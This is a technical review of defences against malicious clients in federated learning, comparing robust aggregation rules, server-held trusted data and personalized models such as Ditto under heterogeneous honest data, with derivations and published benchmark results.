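# Personalized and clustered federated learning as a defence against malicious clients when honest data differ

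## Why one shared model is hard to defend when honest clients differ

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stay with whoever collected them. The participants, called *clients*, may be hospitals, banks or phones. Each client computes an improvement to the model from its own records and sends only the improvement to a central server, which merges what it receives. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software library for testing the security of such systems, gives two reasons for working this way. Law and ethics often forbid hospitals and banks to pool sensitive data, and large models need more computing than one site can easily supply.

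The server cannot see the clients' data, so it cannot check whether an update came from honest training. A client may have faulty hardware, tampered data, or an owner who wants the model to fail. The literature calls all such clients *Byzantine*, a term from 1980s research on unreliable computers, and assumes that they may send anything. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, also assume that these clients can collude and know the state of every other client.

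Most defences try to protect one model that all clients share. They work reasonably well when honest clients hold similar data but much worse when their data differ, and no defence can fully prevent this drop in performance.

### A round of training and what an attacker may want from it

Suppose there are N clients, each with m samples, and f of the clients are Byzantine. The server may know an upper limit on f but not which clients are the attackers. In each round, the server sends out the model's current parameters, a long list of numbers θ. Each honest client computes the gradient of its loss, the direction in which a small change of θ would raise the error on its own data fastest, and sends it back. The server combines the N vectors it receives into a single vector R and moves the parameters a small step the other way, to θ − γR, where γ is the learning rate. In federated averaging, a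 widely used variant, each client takes several such steps alone and returns the total change, but the server still has to merge N vectors without knowing which came from attackers.

The simplest way to merge the clients' updates is to take their mean, but one attacker is enough to defeat this. If nine honest clients send numbers that add up to s, a malicious tenth client can make the average exactly v by sending 10v − s.

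Much of the research concerns attackers who want the model to perform badly. In sign flipping, the attacker sends the negative of an honest gradient, and in label flipping, the attacker trains on wrongly labelled examples. A Little Is Enough is a subtler attack in which the attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates, then send the mean shifted by a small multiple of the standard deviation, so that each false update falls within the normal spread of honest ones. All three attacks eventually show up as lower accuracy.

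A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs intact and appears only on inputs carrying a trigger. For example, a small patch in the corner of a photograph can make the model give whatever label the attacker chose. Karimireddy and colleagues left backdoors as an open problem, and the error bounds below concern the model's overall quality.

### Robust rules and unusual honest clients

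*Heterogeneity* is the difference between honest clients' data. A children's hospital and a heart clinic see different patients, so even with perfect equipment and good faith they compute different gradients. The usual measure takes the honest clients' gradients at some θ and asks how far, on average, they lie from their own mean:

(1/|H|) Σ_{i∈H} ‖∇L_i(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ G² for every θ.

Here H is the set of honest clients, L_i is the loss on client i's data and L_H is the average of those losses over H. If all honest clients had the same data, G would be zero.

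*Robust aggregation* replaces the mean with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. The trimmed mean discards the f largest and f smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Krum selects the one update closest to its neighbours. An honest client with rare data can also be an outlier, so these rules limit its influence too.

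Karimireddy and colleagues showed how much accuracy robust aggregation rules can lose even with no attacker present. They spread images of handwritten digits over 20 clients, gave the clients different digits, and made each successive digit rarer than the last. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for Krum, 82.6% for the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates) and 80.4% for the coordinate-wise median. They say that a model with scores at that level has learned only the two or three most common digits. Centered clipping lost no accuracy. It shortens long updates instead of discarding them, but someone has to choose the length above which it does so, and the right length depends on how widely the honest updates spread.

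They then used the same weakness to design an attack called *mimic*, in which all the attackers copy one honest client. Every vector the server receives is one that an honest client computed, so there is nothing to filter out, but the copied client is counted several times. With 5 attackers among 25 clients holding different digits, Krum's accuracy fell to 37.3% and the coordinate-wise median's to 64.3%, while plain averaging, which has no protection, kept 92.7%.

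*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proposed nearest-neighbour mixing to make robust rules work better when honest data differ. Before applying a robust rule, the server replaces each update with the average of the N − f updates nearest to it, including itself, which draws the honest updates closer together. The paper tested this on the digits task with very uneven data, 17 clients, 4 of them attackers, and five different attacks. Against the attack that hurt it most, the trimmed mean reached 27% accuracy alone and 79% with mixing, compared with 98% for the same system without attackers. González and colleagues include mixing and three other preparatory steps in their 2025 library, but still warn that robust rules can mistake honest updates for outliers when data differ strongly.

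### The error that more training does not remove

How much of the gap is the fault of the rules, and how much is unavoidable? To answer this one needs a measure of how good a rule is, and the one that Allouah and colleagues introduced in *Fixing by Mixing* has become standard. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for all inputs x₁, …, x_N and every set S of N − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, x_N) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} ‖x_i − x̄_S‖²,

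where x̄_S is the mean of the inputs in S. In words, the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest mean is at most κ times the variance of the honest inputs. The condition covers every set of that size because nobody knows which one is the honest set. A small *robustness coefficient* κ means a good rule.

No rule can achieve a κ below f/(N − 2f), which is close to f/N when attackers are few. The trimmed mean comes within a constant factor of this limit as long as attackers are clearly fewer than half of the clients. The median and Krum do not, because their κ stays above one third even with a single attacker among thousands of clients. With 100 clients and 5 attackers, the limit is 0.056, while Allouah and colleagues proved values of 0.35 for the trimmed mean and about 4.5 for the median. Mixing reduces κ for the median and Krum to the order of f/N.

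The coefficient carries over directly to training. Suppose the server runs T rounds with an (f, κ)-robust rule and keeps the model from the round in which the combined gradient was shortest. Then for that model

‖∇L_H‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L(L_H(θ₀) − L*)/T,

where θ₀ is the starting point, L* the lowest value the honest loss can take, and L a constant for how fast gradients can change. A gradient of zero would mean that no small change could improve the model for the honest clients as a body, so the left side measures how much improvement remains within reach. The second term on the right shrinks as the rounds go by. The first has no T in it. Training for ten times as long leaves 4κG² exactly where it was.

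Every method has an error floor of this kind, so the floor is not the result of a loose proof. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that for any algorithm, there is some set of clients on which it leaves a squared gradient of order (f/N)G², however many gradients it computes. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* that with one common model, the error from robust aggregation stays above zero even if each client has unlimited data. G² measures how much the clients' data sources differ, and collecting more data from each source does not reduce that difference.

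### Ten clients, two explanations

A small example shows where the floor comes from. Ten clients each report one number, and the server must estimate the mean of the honest clients' numbers. Seven clients report 0 and three report 10. Up to three of the ten may be attackers.

Suppose a server receives seven reports of 0 and three of 10, and must estimate the mean of the honest ones. If the three tens are false, the right answer is 0. If the tens are honest and three of the zeros come from attackers imitating the majority, the honest reports are four zeros and three tens, and the right answer is 30/7, or about 4.29. The server receives the same ten reports in both cases, so it gives the same answer. Since the two right answers are 4.29 apart, that answer must be wrong by at least 2.14 in one of the cases.

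| The server's answer | Error if the tens are attackers | Error if three zeros are attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (median, or trimmed mean) | 0 | 4.29 |
| 2.14 (halfway) | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 3 (plain average) | 3 | 1.29 |

An (f, κ)-robust rule must return 0 here. When S is the seven zeros, the variance is zero, so the condition forces the rule to return their mean. If the three tens are honest, the honest clients are those three and four of the zeros, and the rule is off by 4.29. The square of that error is 18.4 and the variance of the honest values is 24.5, a ratio of exactly 0.75, which is f/(N − 2f) for these ten clients. Allouah and colleagues used this argument to prove that κ cannot be smaller than f/(N − 2f).

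The clients in the example report exact values, with no noise, so the server would learn no more from a thousand rounds of the same reports than from the first. Karimireddy and colleagues describe much the same dilemma. An update that looks unusual may be an attack, which the server should ignore, or it may come from a client with unusual data, which makes it a valuable source of specialised information. The server cannot tell which from the update itself.

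### How seriously to take the floor

The floor describes the worst case and depends on an assumption about how honest gradients vary. Karimireddy and colleagues also offered a way to avoid it. Suppose the honest gradients differ by at most B² times the squared average gradient. As training approaches the best model, the average gradient goes to zero, and so do the differences. Late in training, the honest updates agree, an attacker stands out, and the model converges to the true optimum, provided that B² is small enough for the share of attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that large neural networks usually meet this condition because they have enough parameters to fit every client's data at once.

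I̶t is easy to think of cases where they cannot.

If two phone users finish the same phrase with different words, no single model, however large, can suggest the word each of them wants after that phrase.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, found trouble in the other direction: the bound G² may not exist. Their counterexample is a regression with one parameter θ and two honest clients, each with a single data point. One client's gradient is θ and the other's is always 0, so their variance is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ does. The authors therefore allowed the variance to be as large as G² + B²‖∇L_H‖², which covers regression, and worked out the consequences. The share of attackers that any method can withstand drops from one half to 1/(2 + B²). Below that share, the honest loss still ends up above its minimum by at least

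(1/8μ) · f/(N − (2 + B²)f) · G²,

where μ is a lower limit on how sharply the honest loss curves. For ten clients with three attackers, raising B² from 0 to 1 makes this four times as large, and at B² = 4/3 no guarantee of any kind is left.

In the proof, two scenarios produce the same set of reports, as in the ten-client case, but with loss curves in place of numbers. The clients who are honest in both scenarios have nearly flat losses, so they have little effect on where the best shared model lies. A few clients with steep losses determine its location, and these clients are honest in one scenario and attackers in the other.

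Results in practice can be better than this floor suggests. In a regression test by Allouah and colleagues, seven honest clients held one data point each and three attackers tried four different attacks, yet training with the trimmed mean and mixing still succeeded. Allouah and colleagues also warn that measured values of G² can be so large that the older bound is uninformative. The floor is therefore a poor predictor of a particular system's accuracy, but it is much better evidence that no cleverer rule for merging updates will eliminate the problem for clients whose needs really conflict.

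### What a single client wants

So far the server's goal has been a single answer that is right for the honest clients on average. In the ten-client example, suppose the tens are honest and the server somehow learns who the attackers are, so it returns the correct mean, 4.29. Even though the defence has succeeded completely, no honest client gets the answer it needs. The error is 4.29 for the four honest clients whose value is 0 and 5.71 for the three whose value is 10.

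Unlike the server, a client that wants only its own value knows that its own data are honest. In the example, it need only read off its own number. *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients* (Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues, 2024) defines the client's goal as a low local risk, which is the expected loss on fresh data from that client's own source. This risk may still be high for a model that does well on average.

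The simplest way to pursue that goal is *local training*, in which each client learns only from its own m samples. Other clients can't poison its model, because it receives nothing from them. The limitation is that a client may have too little data. If single readings scatter around a client's true value with variance σ², the average of m readings has an expected squared error of σ²/m. With a standard deviation of 10, a client with 25 readings is typically off by 2, and one with 2,500 readings by 0.2. Either would have done better alone than with the shared 4.29. But if the honest values had been close together, the client with 25 readings would have had much to gain from the others.

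Local training is therefore the baseline that any scheme has to beat. A client that ends up with a worse model than it would have trained alone has been harmed by joining, even if clients do better on average. Allouah and colleagues treat local training and the fully shared robust model as two ends of one scale. They conclude that when attackers are present and clients differ noticeably, the fully shared model is usually not the best choice, and that for simple enough tasks, local training is often better.

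Between the two ends lie three main ways of leaving the single model without giving up on the other clients:

- Li, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Ditto*, give each client a model of its own and penalise it for straying from a shared one.
- Clustered federated learning sorts the clients into groups by similarity and trains one model per group.
- With a shared representation and private heads, the design that Toso and colleagues analyse, all clients train a common feature extractor and each fits its own output layer.

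Every one of them keeps some traffic between clients, and so keeps some way in for an attacker.

### What the usual score leaves out

Researchers mostly compare such schemes by mean test accuracy over honest clients. Li and colleagues call one model more robust than another to a given attack if, after training under that attack, its mean test performance on the honest devices is higher. González and colleagues' library runs a set of attacks, records the best accuracy reached during training under each, and reports the lowest of these figures, so that a rule cannot score well by resisting only the attack its designers had in mind. The score is still generous, because a server under attack may not know which round produced the best model.

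Mean accuracy can hide poor performance on individual clients. If nine honest clients have 95% accuracy and the tenth has 45%, the mean is 90%, the same as if all ten had 90%. The tenth client is likely to be the one with unusual data, whose updates a robust rule discards. Li and colleagues therefore also report the spread of test performance across honest devices, and count a model as fairer when the spread is smaller. The spread still does not show whether a particular client would have done better alone, which requires comparing the shared model with local training for each client.

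A model with a working backdoor can score as well as a clean one, both on average and for every client separately, because honest clients' test data do not contain the trigger. Detecting the backdoor requires a separate test on inputs that do contain it. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of those inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants.

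## The case for keeping one shared model

The error floor, 4κG², depends on how much honest gradients differ, which depends on both the model and the clients' data. A defender who keeps a single model can try to make honest gradients agree, or give the server a way to judge updates other than comparing them with each other.

### When honest gradients come to agree

To escape the floor, Karimireddy and colleagues replaced the constant G² with a bound that shrinks during training:

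(1/|H|) Σ_{i∈H} ‖∇L_i(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ B² ‖∇L_H(θ)‖² for every θ.

At the best shared model the right side is zero, so the left side must be zero too. Because the left side is an average of squares, each honest client's own gradient must also be zero there, and no honest client could improve the model for itself by a small change. A large enough network can come close to meeting this condition.

The error of an (f, κ)-robust rule shrinks as the honest clients' disagreement shrinks, so nobody has to adjust the rule during training. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training under this condition converges to the optimum when B² is small enough. In *Trial and Trust*, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025) mistakenly cite them as showing that attackers prevent training from reaching an arbitrarily chosen accuracy even under this condition.

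The tolerable share of attackers, 1/(2 + B²), falls as B² grows. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) gives a worst-case value for B² of 2(L/μ − 1), where L and μ are upper and lower limits on how sharply the losses curve. If the sharpest curvature is ten times the gentlest, B² could be as high as 18, and the guarantee would hold only if fewer than one client in twenty were malicious. B² may be much smaller for real losses, but a shared optimum alone does not make a system safe against many attackers.

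Some differences between honest clients shrink without a larger model. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) splits the gradient in linear regression into parts caused by differences in the clients' true parameters, limited samples, and label noise. If clients draw their inputs from the same population, more data per client reduces the sampling error and averages out the noise, but the differences in true parameters remain. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) reach a similar conclusion for training in general in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*. Momentum, which averages each client's recent gradients, reduces the error from random sampling, but heterogeneity still sets a minimum error.

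Clients may also differ only in how common each class is. Suppose 10% of one hospital's patients have a disease and 50% of another's do, but the disease looks the same in both places. Each hospital can weight its examples so that sick patients count for, say, 30% of its loss. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) proves that with such weights the differences between honest gradients vanish as the clients' datasets grow. Attackers can still distort the shared class proportions, most of all by putting all their weight on the class that has the least weight among honest clients.

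More data or a larger network would not help the two phone users who finish the same phrase with different words. Suppose one always continues with "tea" and the other with "coffee", and the model gives "tea" a probability of p. With the usual logarithmic loss, the gradient with respect to the model's score for "tea" is p − 1 for the first user and p for the second. Their average is p − ½, so the best shared model has p = ½. The average gradient is then zero, but the two users' gradients are −½ and +½, with a variance of ¼, so no value of B satisfies the condition. If the designers added the user's identity to the input, a large network could fit both users, but it would then be a personalized model, even though it is stored in one file.

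### A server with data of its own

In the ten-client example, the server had only the ten reports, so it could not choose between two explanations. A few trustworthy readings of its own would help.

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes FLTrust, a method from 2020. In each round, the server computes an update g₀ from a small clean dataset and compares it with each client's update g_i. The client's trust score is the cosine of the angle between g_i and g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server then rescales every update to the length of g₀ and averages them, weighted by trust score. A client whose update points away from the server's therefore has no influence, however many other clients collude with it.

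One concern with server learning is that the server's data may not resemble the clients'. Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, tested this with 900 examples that deliberately differed from the clients' data. For EMNIST, a task with handwritten letters and digits, the server had characters generated from a cursive font. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it had pictures from another collection that lacks one of those classes, frogs. Training on the server's data alone gave at most about 22% accuracy on either task.

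In each round the server gives client i's update Δ_i the score

−⟨Δ_i, ∇L₀⟩ − ρ‖Δ_i‖²,

where L₀ is the loss on the server's data. The first term estimates how much the update would reduce that loss, and the second penalises long updates. The server discards the half with the lowest scores, takes the geometric median of the rest, limits its length, and then trains the result briefly on its own data.

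Half of the attackers flipped the signs of their updates, and the other half trained on wrong labels. The researchers divided the data using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to give clients uneven mixtures of classes. They set its parameter to 0.1, which makes the mixtures very uneven; larger values make them more alike. The table gives test accuracy with and without the server's data. The weight on server training was the same throughout.

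| Task | Attackers | Geometric median alone | With server data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 0% | 85.0% | 83.5% |
| EMNIST | 30% | 81.5% | 83.3% |
| EMNIST | 60% | 4.8% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 71.4% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 61.4% | 64.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 11.8% | 44.6% |

The gains with 60% attackers are remarkable, because no rule that only compares updates can work when most of them are false. With 30% attackers the gains are modest, and with none the extra steps lose 1.5 to 3.6 points. The attackers in this test did not try to get past the filter. An attacker who knows roughly what the server's data look like could search for harmful updates that still score well.

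Molodtsov and colleagues tested a similar idea on heart recordings from five hospitals. Their method, BANT, tries each update on a small set of examples held by the server, in this case 100 recordings from a public dataset. It weights each update in proportion to how much it lowers the loss on those examples, blends that weight with the client's past weights, and ignores any update that raises the loss. The researchers scored detection of atrial fibrillation by the square root of sensitivity times specificity, for which 1 is perfect. BANT scored 0.953 without attackers, 0.956 when three of the five hospitals trained on wrong labels, and 0.947 when two used the A Little Is Enough attack. Centered clipping with mixing, which uses no server data, scored 0.840 and 0.876 in the two attacks. FLTrust, which does use server data, scored 0.952 in the first but only 0.017 in the second, so the protection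 depends on how the server uses its data.

Two variants of BANT reached peak accuracies of 85 to 88% on CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, when 40 to 70% of clients were attackers. This test was easier than Mai and colleagues' because the server's 500 examples came from CIFAR-10 itself.

The guarantee for BANT still has a floor. It contains a term 3δ₁, where δ₁ bounds the squared distance of any honest gradient from the average, and a term that shrinks as the server's dataset grows. The first term does not depend on the number of attackers, which is an advantage when they are in the majority, because ordinary robust rules then guarantee nothing. But with 5 attackers among 100 clients, a rule with the best possible κ would have a floor of only 0.22G², while BANT's first term would be at least 3G², because δ₁ is at least G². These guarantees suggest that trusted data are most valuable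 when there are many attackers.

### How robust rules do in recent tests

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences against 15 attacks, with data either identically distributed across clients or split unevenly with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. For handwritten digits with one gradient per round, they averaged each defence's accuracy over eight attacks that aim to make the model perform badly. Accuracy was lower with uneven data, falling from 91.9% to 52.3% for the median and from 72.6% to 39.8% for the trimmed mean, which did worse than plain averaging (47.0%). FLTrust fell only from 95.4% to 88.3%. It was the only defence to average about 80% over all the uneven settings, but its server's data came from the same distribution as the clients'.

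Robust rules did much better on CIFAR-10 when clients trained for several passes between rounds. One such rule, DnC, discards the updates that stand out most along their main direction of variation. With uneven data, accuracy was 75.4% for DnC, 71.0% for the median and 56.8% for plain averaging. DnC and the median were both within about a point of their results on identical data. This is probably the best recent evidence that a shared model can work under moderate heterogeneity without trusted data.

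However, averaging results over several attacks can hide how badly a defence does against the worst one. *ProDiGy* (2025) reports the worst result over several attacks for ten clients, three of them attackers, on unevenly split CIFAR-10. Its own method, which compares how close and how dissimilar the updates are, also lost accuracy, and the competing rules often had an accuracy of about 10%, no better than random guessing.

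In some tests, the defence lowers accuracy more than the attack does. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) tested defences on uneven CIFAR-10 data, with four of ten clients using the A Little Is Enough attack. Accuracy was 14.8% with Multi-Krum, which averages several updates that lie close to their neighbours, and 31.8% with the median. The paper's own method, FedTether, reached 56.6%, almost the same as plain averaging with no defence.

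*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) tested its method on CIFAR-100 with different shares of attackers and degrees of heterogeneity. Under label flipping, accuracy fell from 42.3% to 37.5% as attackers rose from 10% to 40% of the clients. When the data were split more unevenly, it fell from 32.1% to 21.5%. The more uneven split therefore lowered accuracy by about 10 points with 10% attackers and 16 points with 40%.

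Backdoors change the ranking of the defences. Zhang and colleagues tested FLTrust and Multi-Krum on uneven CIFAR-10 data with several local passes, under data-poisoning attacks that were mostly backdoors. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 71.5% for FLTrust and 71.9% for Multi-Krum, but the average attack success rate was 45.1% for FLTrust and 8.2% for Multi-Krum. A likely reason is that the clean examples on FLTrust's server contain no trigger, so a backdoored update can look helpful on them.

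Most of these tests divide a standard dataset among artificial clients. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) instead uses the real divisions between hospitals, which may leave only a few clients of very different sizes. Krum's guarantee requires more than 2f + 2 clients, so with five hospitals it covers a single attacker. If the server weights hospitals by their number of records, the attackers' share of the data matters rather than their number. One hospital with 55% of the records would determine every result of a weighted median. The benchmark also separates the damage done by an attack from the loss of the attacking hospital's data, which no defence could recover.

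### Uses that need one model

Zhang and colleagues list existing uses of federated learning, including word and emoji prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard and credit rating for small firms at the Chinese bank WeBank. Someone who has just installed a keyboard has typed nothing on it, so the server has no data for fitting a personal model or for assigning them to a group of similar clients. The keyboard therefore has to come with a model that works tolerably for new users. The same is true of a model that hospitals publish for clinics outside their group.

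If every bank in a federation had its own credit-rating model, two firms with identical accounts could get different ratings depending on where they applied. An auditor checking for errors, bias or known backdoors would also have to examine every bank's model, including any components kept from the server, instead of a single shared model.

These needs do not rule out personalization for clients that have data, but somebody must still defend a shared model. Ditto, for example, trains a shared model alongside the private ones and can protect it with clipping.

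### Clients who want different answers

Even a perfectly defended shared model works badly for honest clients whose needs conflict, and trusted data can make this worse for some of them. Suppose the server's examples of the phone users' phrase all end in "tea". The server's gradient is then p − 1 and the coffee drinker's is p, so they always have opposite signs and a cosine of −1. FLTrust therefore gives the coffee drinker a weight of zero in every round. As p approaches 1, this honest user gets the wrong suggestion every time. If half of the server's examples end in "coffee", p settles near ½ and neither user gets a reliable suggestion.

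Whoever collects the trusted dataset therefore decides which clients count as normal. Molodtsov and colleagues trained only on patients over 18. If a children's hospital joined their federation and the server's recordings also came only from adults, the hospital's honest updates might well score badly. In the CIFAR-10 test by Mai and colleagues, the server had no pictures of frogs, and it discarded half of the updates in each round whether or not there were attackers. It could easily discard the updates of a client with mostly frog pictures, and overall accuracy would barely reflect the loss.

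Mai and colleagues also found that relying on server data can exclude honest clients on a large scale. Their second filter accepts only updates that point in roughly the same direction as the server's. On EMNIST with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3, no attackers and a heavier weight on server training, accuracy was 61.1% with this filter and 85.5% with no filter. The model had settled where the server's own loss was low, and the filter then rejected the clients' updates.

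The server could avoid such exclusions if it had a dataset that represented every honest client. Molodtsov and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because collecting the data would undermine the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect.

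## Giving each client its own model, held near a shared one: Ditto

In Ditto, each client trains a private model on its own data and keeps that model near the shared one. These data represent the client even though the server rarely has data that represent every honest client.

### Fairness against robustness

Li and colleagues argue that fairness and robustness compete when all clients have to use the same model. A common way to make a model fairer is to give more weight to clients whose data it performs badly on. The model also performs badly on poisoned data, so attackers gain weight along with honest clients whose data is unusual.

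They tested this with TERM, a fair training method, on FEMNIST, a handwriting task in which each of 205 clients is one writer. Without attackers, TERM reached 80.9% accuracy and plain averaging 80.4%. When 20% of the clients trained on random labels, TERM fell to 63.6% but plain averaging only to 77.3%. When 20% sent random parameters instead, TERM fell to 44.0% and plain averaging to 77.4%.

Robust rules have the opposite fault. On the same task without attackers, Krum lowered mean accuracy from 80.4% to 71.7% and raised the standard deviation across clients from 11 to 16 points. In a more uneven version, each of 100 clients had only five of the 62 kinds of character. Also without attackers, the median reached 7.9% accuracy, plain averaging 72.0% and local training 91.5%.

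When a server trains only one model, some clients are hurt whether it gives more or less weight to those the model serves badly. Giving each client a private model eases this conflict because an unusual client no longer depends only on the shared one.

### The objective and the algorithm

Client k chooses its private model v to minimise

F_k(v) + (λ_D/2)‖v − w‖²,

where F_k is the loss on client k's own data, w is the shared model and λ_D is the *pull strength*. At λ_D = 0 the penalty vanishes and the client is training locally. As λ_D grows, v moves towards w, and in the limit every client uses the shared model.

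Training alternates between the two models. In each round:

1. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current shared model w.
2. Each chosen client makes a copy of w and trains it for a few steps on its own data, as in ordinary federated averaging.
3. The client then takes a few steps on its private model, replacing v with v − η(∇F_k(v) + λ_D(v − w)), where η is the learning rate.
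4. The client sends the server the change in its copy of w and keeps v to itself.
5. The server merges the changes into a new w.

The shared model w never depends on the private ones, so Ditto sends only what federated averaging already sends over the network. Each client does more computing, however, and has to store its private model v between rounds. An attacker can influence another client's private model only through w, in step 3.

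This separation also lets the server replace plain averaging in step 5 with any other method of training the shared model. Li and colleagues proved that if every F_k is strongly convex, meaning its curvature never drops below a positive limit, the private models converge at the same rate as the shared one, up to a constant factor.

Earlier methods of this kind mostly pull the private models towards their average. L2SGD, for example, minimises F_k(v) + (λ_D/2)‖v − v̄‖², where v̄ is the mean of all the private models, so the private models determine the shared one. FedProx uses the same squared penalty, but only to keep local training from drifting, and it produces a single model.

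### The best pull strength against noisy attackers

To see how strong the pull should be, Li and colleagues studied a problem in which each client estimates one number. The true values of honest clients vary around an unknown centre θ with variance σ_h², the *honest spread*. Client k takes m readings of its own value, each with noise variance σ², and computes their mean x̄_k. Its loss is half the squared distance from x̄_k, so Ditto gives the estimate

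v̂_k = (x̄_k + λ_D·w)/(1 + λ_D),

where w is the plain average of all N clients' means.

Without attackers, the best pull strength is σ²/(m·σ_h²), the uncertainty in a client's own mean divided by the honest spread. A client with few readings should lean on the others, and a client whose peers differ widely should not. If f of the clients are attackers whose underlying values vary around θ with a larger variance σ_a², the best choice is

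λ_D* = (σ²/m) · N / (N·σ_h² + (f/(N − 1))·(σ_a² − σ_h²)).

The best strength for the pull toward the shared model, λ_D*, decreases as attackers become stronger or more numerous. If any such attackers are present, λ_D* is finite even when all honest clients have the same true value, so the fully shared model is no longer the best one.

Suppose there are 100 clients with 25 readings each, a noise standard deviation of 10, and a standard deviation of 2 between honest clients. With local training, each client uses its own mean, which has an expected squared error of 4. Without attackers, λ_D* is 1 and Ditto cuts that error to about 2.0. If 10 clients are attackers with a standard deviation of 20, λ_D* drops only to 0.91. If the attackers' standard deviation is 100, λ_D* drops to 0.28 and the expected squared error is 3.1, still lower than with local training.

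These attackers do little damage because the model represents their values as extra noise around θ, the honest clients' own centre, so a false report that is much too high tends to cancel one that is much too low. The theorem proves that Ditto with λ_D* is optimal only for a client that knows nothing beyond its own mean and the plain average of the others' means. A server that looked at the individual reports and limited the extreme ones could do better.

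### Attackers who push the same way

Colluding attackers would not let their errors cancel. Suppose that each of f clients adds the same amount b to its report. The plain average w then moves by f·b/N, and since every honest client gives w a weight of λ_D/(1 + λ_D), its estimate moves by

λ_D/(1 + λ_D) · f·b/N.

With λ_D = 1, 10% attackers and b = 100, that is ½ × 0.1 × 100 = 5. In the example above, where a client working alone is typically off by 2, the expected squared error rises from 2 to 27. Joining is worse than local training once b exceeds about 28. Attackers can make b as large as they like, so no fixed positive λ_D bounds the damage.

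The formula for λ_D* does not protect the client either. Ten independent attackers with a standard deviation of 100 typically move the average by about 3.2, while ten colluders who each add 100 move it by 10. If a client expected independent attackers and set λ_D to 0.28, the colluders would move its model by 2.2. Its expected squared error would be about 7.5, compared with 4 for working alone. The client could choose a smaller λ_D, but the right value depends on b, which it does not know.

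This weakness comes mainly from plain averaging. The honest clients' reports in the example have a standard deviation of about 2.8, so a report shifted by 28 lies ten standard deviations out, and almost any robust rule would limit its effect. For example, Allouah and colleagues proved that the trimmed mean has κ = 0.35 when 5 of the 100 clients are attackers. The honest reports have a variance of about 8, so under this rule w can lie at most √(0.35 × 8) ≈ 1.7 from the honest mean. With λ_D = 1, that error shifts the client's estimate by at most 0.84, however large b is.

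A client with more data can rely less on w, although the error in w remains. With 2,500 readings, λ_D* is 0.01, so only about 1% of any error in w reaches the private estimate. This weak pull toward w also limits what the client gains from the others, and its expected squared error falls only from 0.04 to 0.0396.

### What happened under three attacks

Li and colleagues tested Ditto against three attacks, using neural networks and simpler models. In label poisoning, attackers train on random labels, or on flipped ones if there are only two classes. In the random-update attack, they send Gaussian noise as their update. In model replacement, they scale up a harmful update until it dominates the average. Li and colleagues left backdoors to future work.

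The table gives mean accuracy over honest clients. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing, and each client has five of the ten classes. CelebA is a two-class task in which each client has photographs of one celebrity. The shared model uses plain averaging, both on its own and inside Ditto. Each client chose λ_D from a short list using its own validation data, and knew in advance whether the attack was strong.

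| Task | Attack | Shared model | Local training | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | none | 80.4% | 62.8% | 83.4% |
| FEMNIST | 80% label poisoning | 57.4% | 60.7% | 67.2% |
| FEMNIST | 20% model replacement | 31.4% | 62.0% | 61.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | none | 91.1% | 87.6% | 94.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 80% label poisoning | 75.3% | 87.9% | 90.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50% model replacement | 27.5% | 87.6% | 87.3% |
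| CelebA | none | 91.1% | 69.2% | 91.1% |
| CelebA | 20% model replacement | 51.5% | 69.0% | 68.9% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 36.4% instead of 31.4% for the shared FEMNIST model under 20% model replacement.)

Ditto did best against label poisoning, even with four attackers for every honest client. Clients with random labels resemble the attackers in the theory because their errors partly cancel. Their pictures are also genuine, which probably helps the network learn useful features despite the wrong labels.

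Under the heaviest model replacement attack, Ditto was slightly worse than local training on all three tasks. Keeping the private models only weakly tied to the shared one stopped them from degrading with it, but the clients gained nothing from one another. With fewer attackers, clients could still benefit from one another. On FEMNIST with 10% of clients attacking by model replacement, Ditto reached 68.5% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for local training and 51.7% for the shared model.

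A robust aggregation rule without private models sometimes did much better than Ditto. On CelebA, with 20% of clients carrying out model replacement attacks, the coordinate-wise median reached 87.0% accuracy, 18 percentage points above Ditto. Each client holds too few photographs of its celebrity to train a good model alone, but the task is much the same for every client, so a shared model is worth defending.

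Li and colleagues report that Ditto beat the strongest robust baseline by about 6 points on average across all datasets and attacks. Part of this lead is unrelated to attacks. In one dataset, the task is to predict the tags that users gave their questions on Stack Overflow. With no attackers, the shared model reached 15.5% on this task, local training 31.1% and Ditto 31.7%, so any method that fits a separate model for each user would have a large advantage there.

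### Does the pull itself matter?

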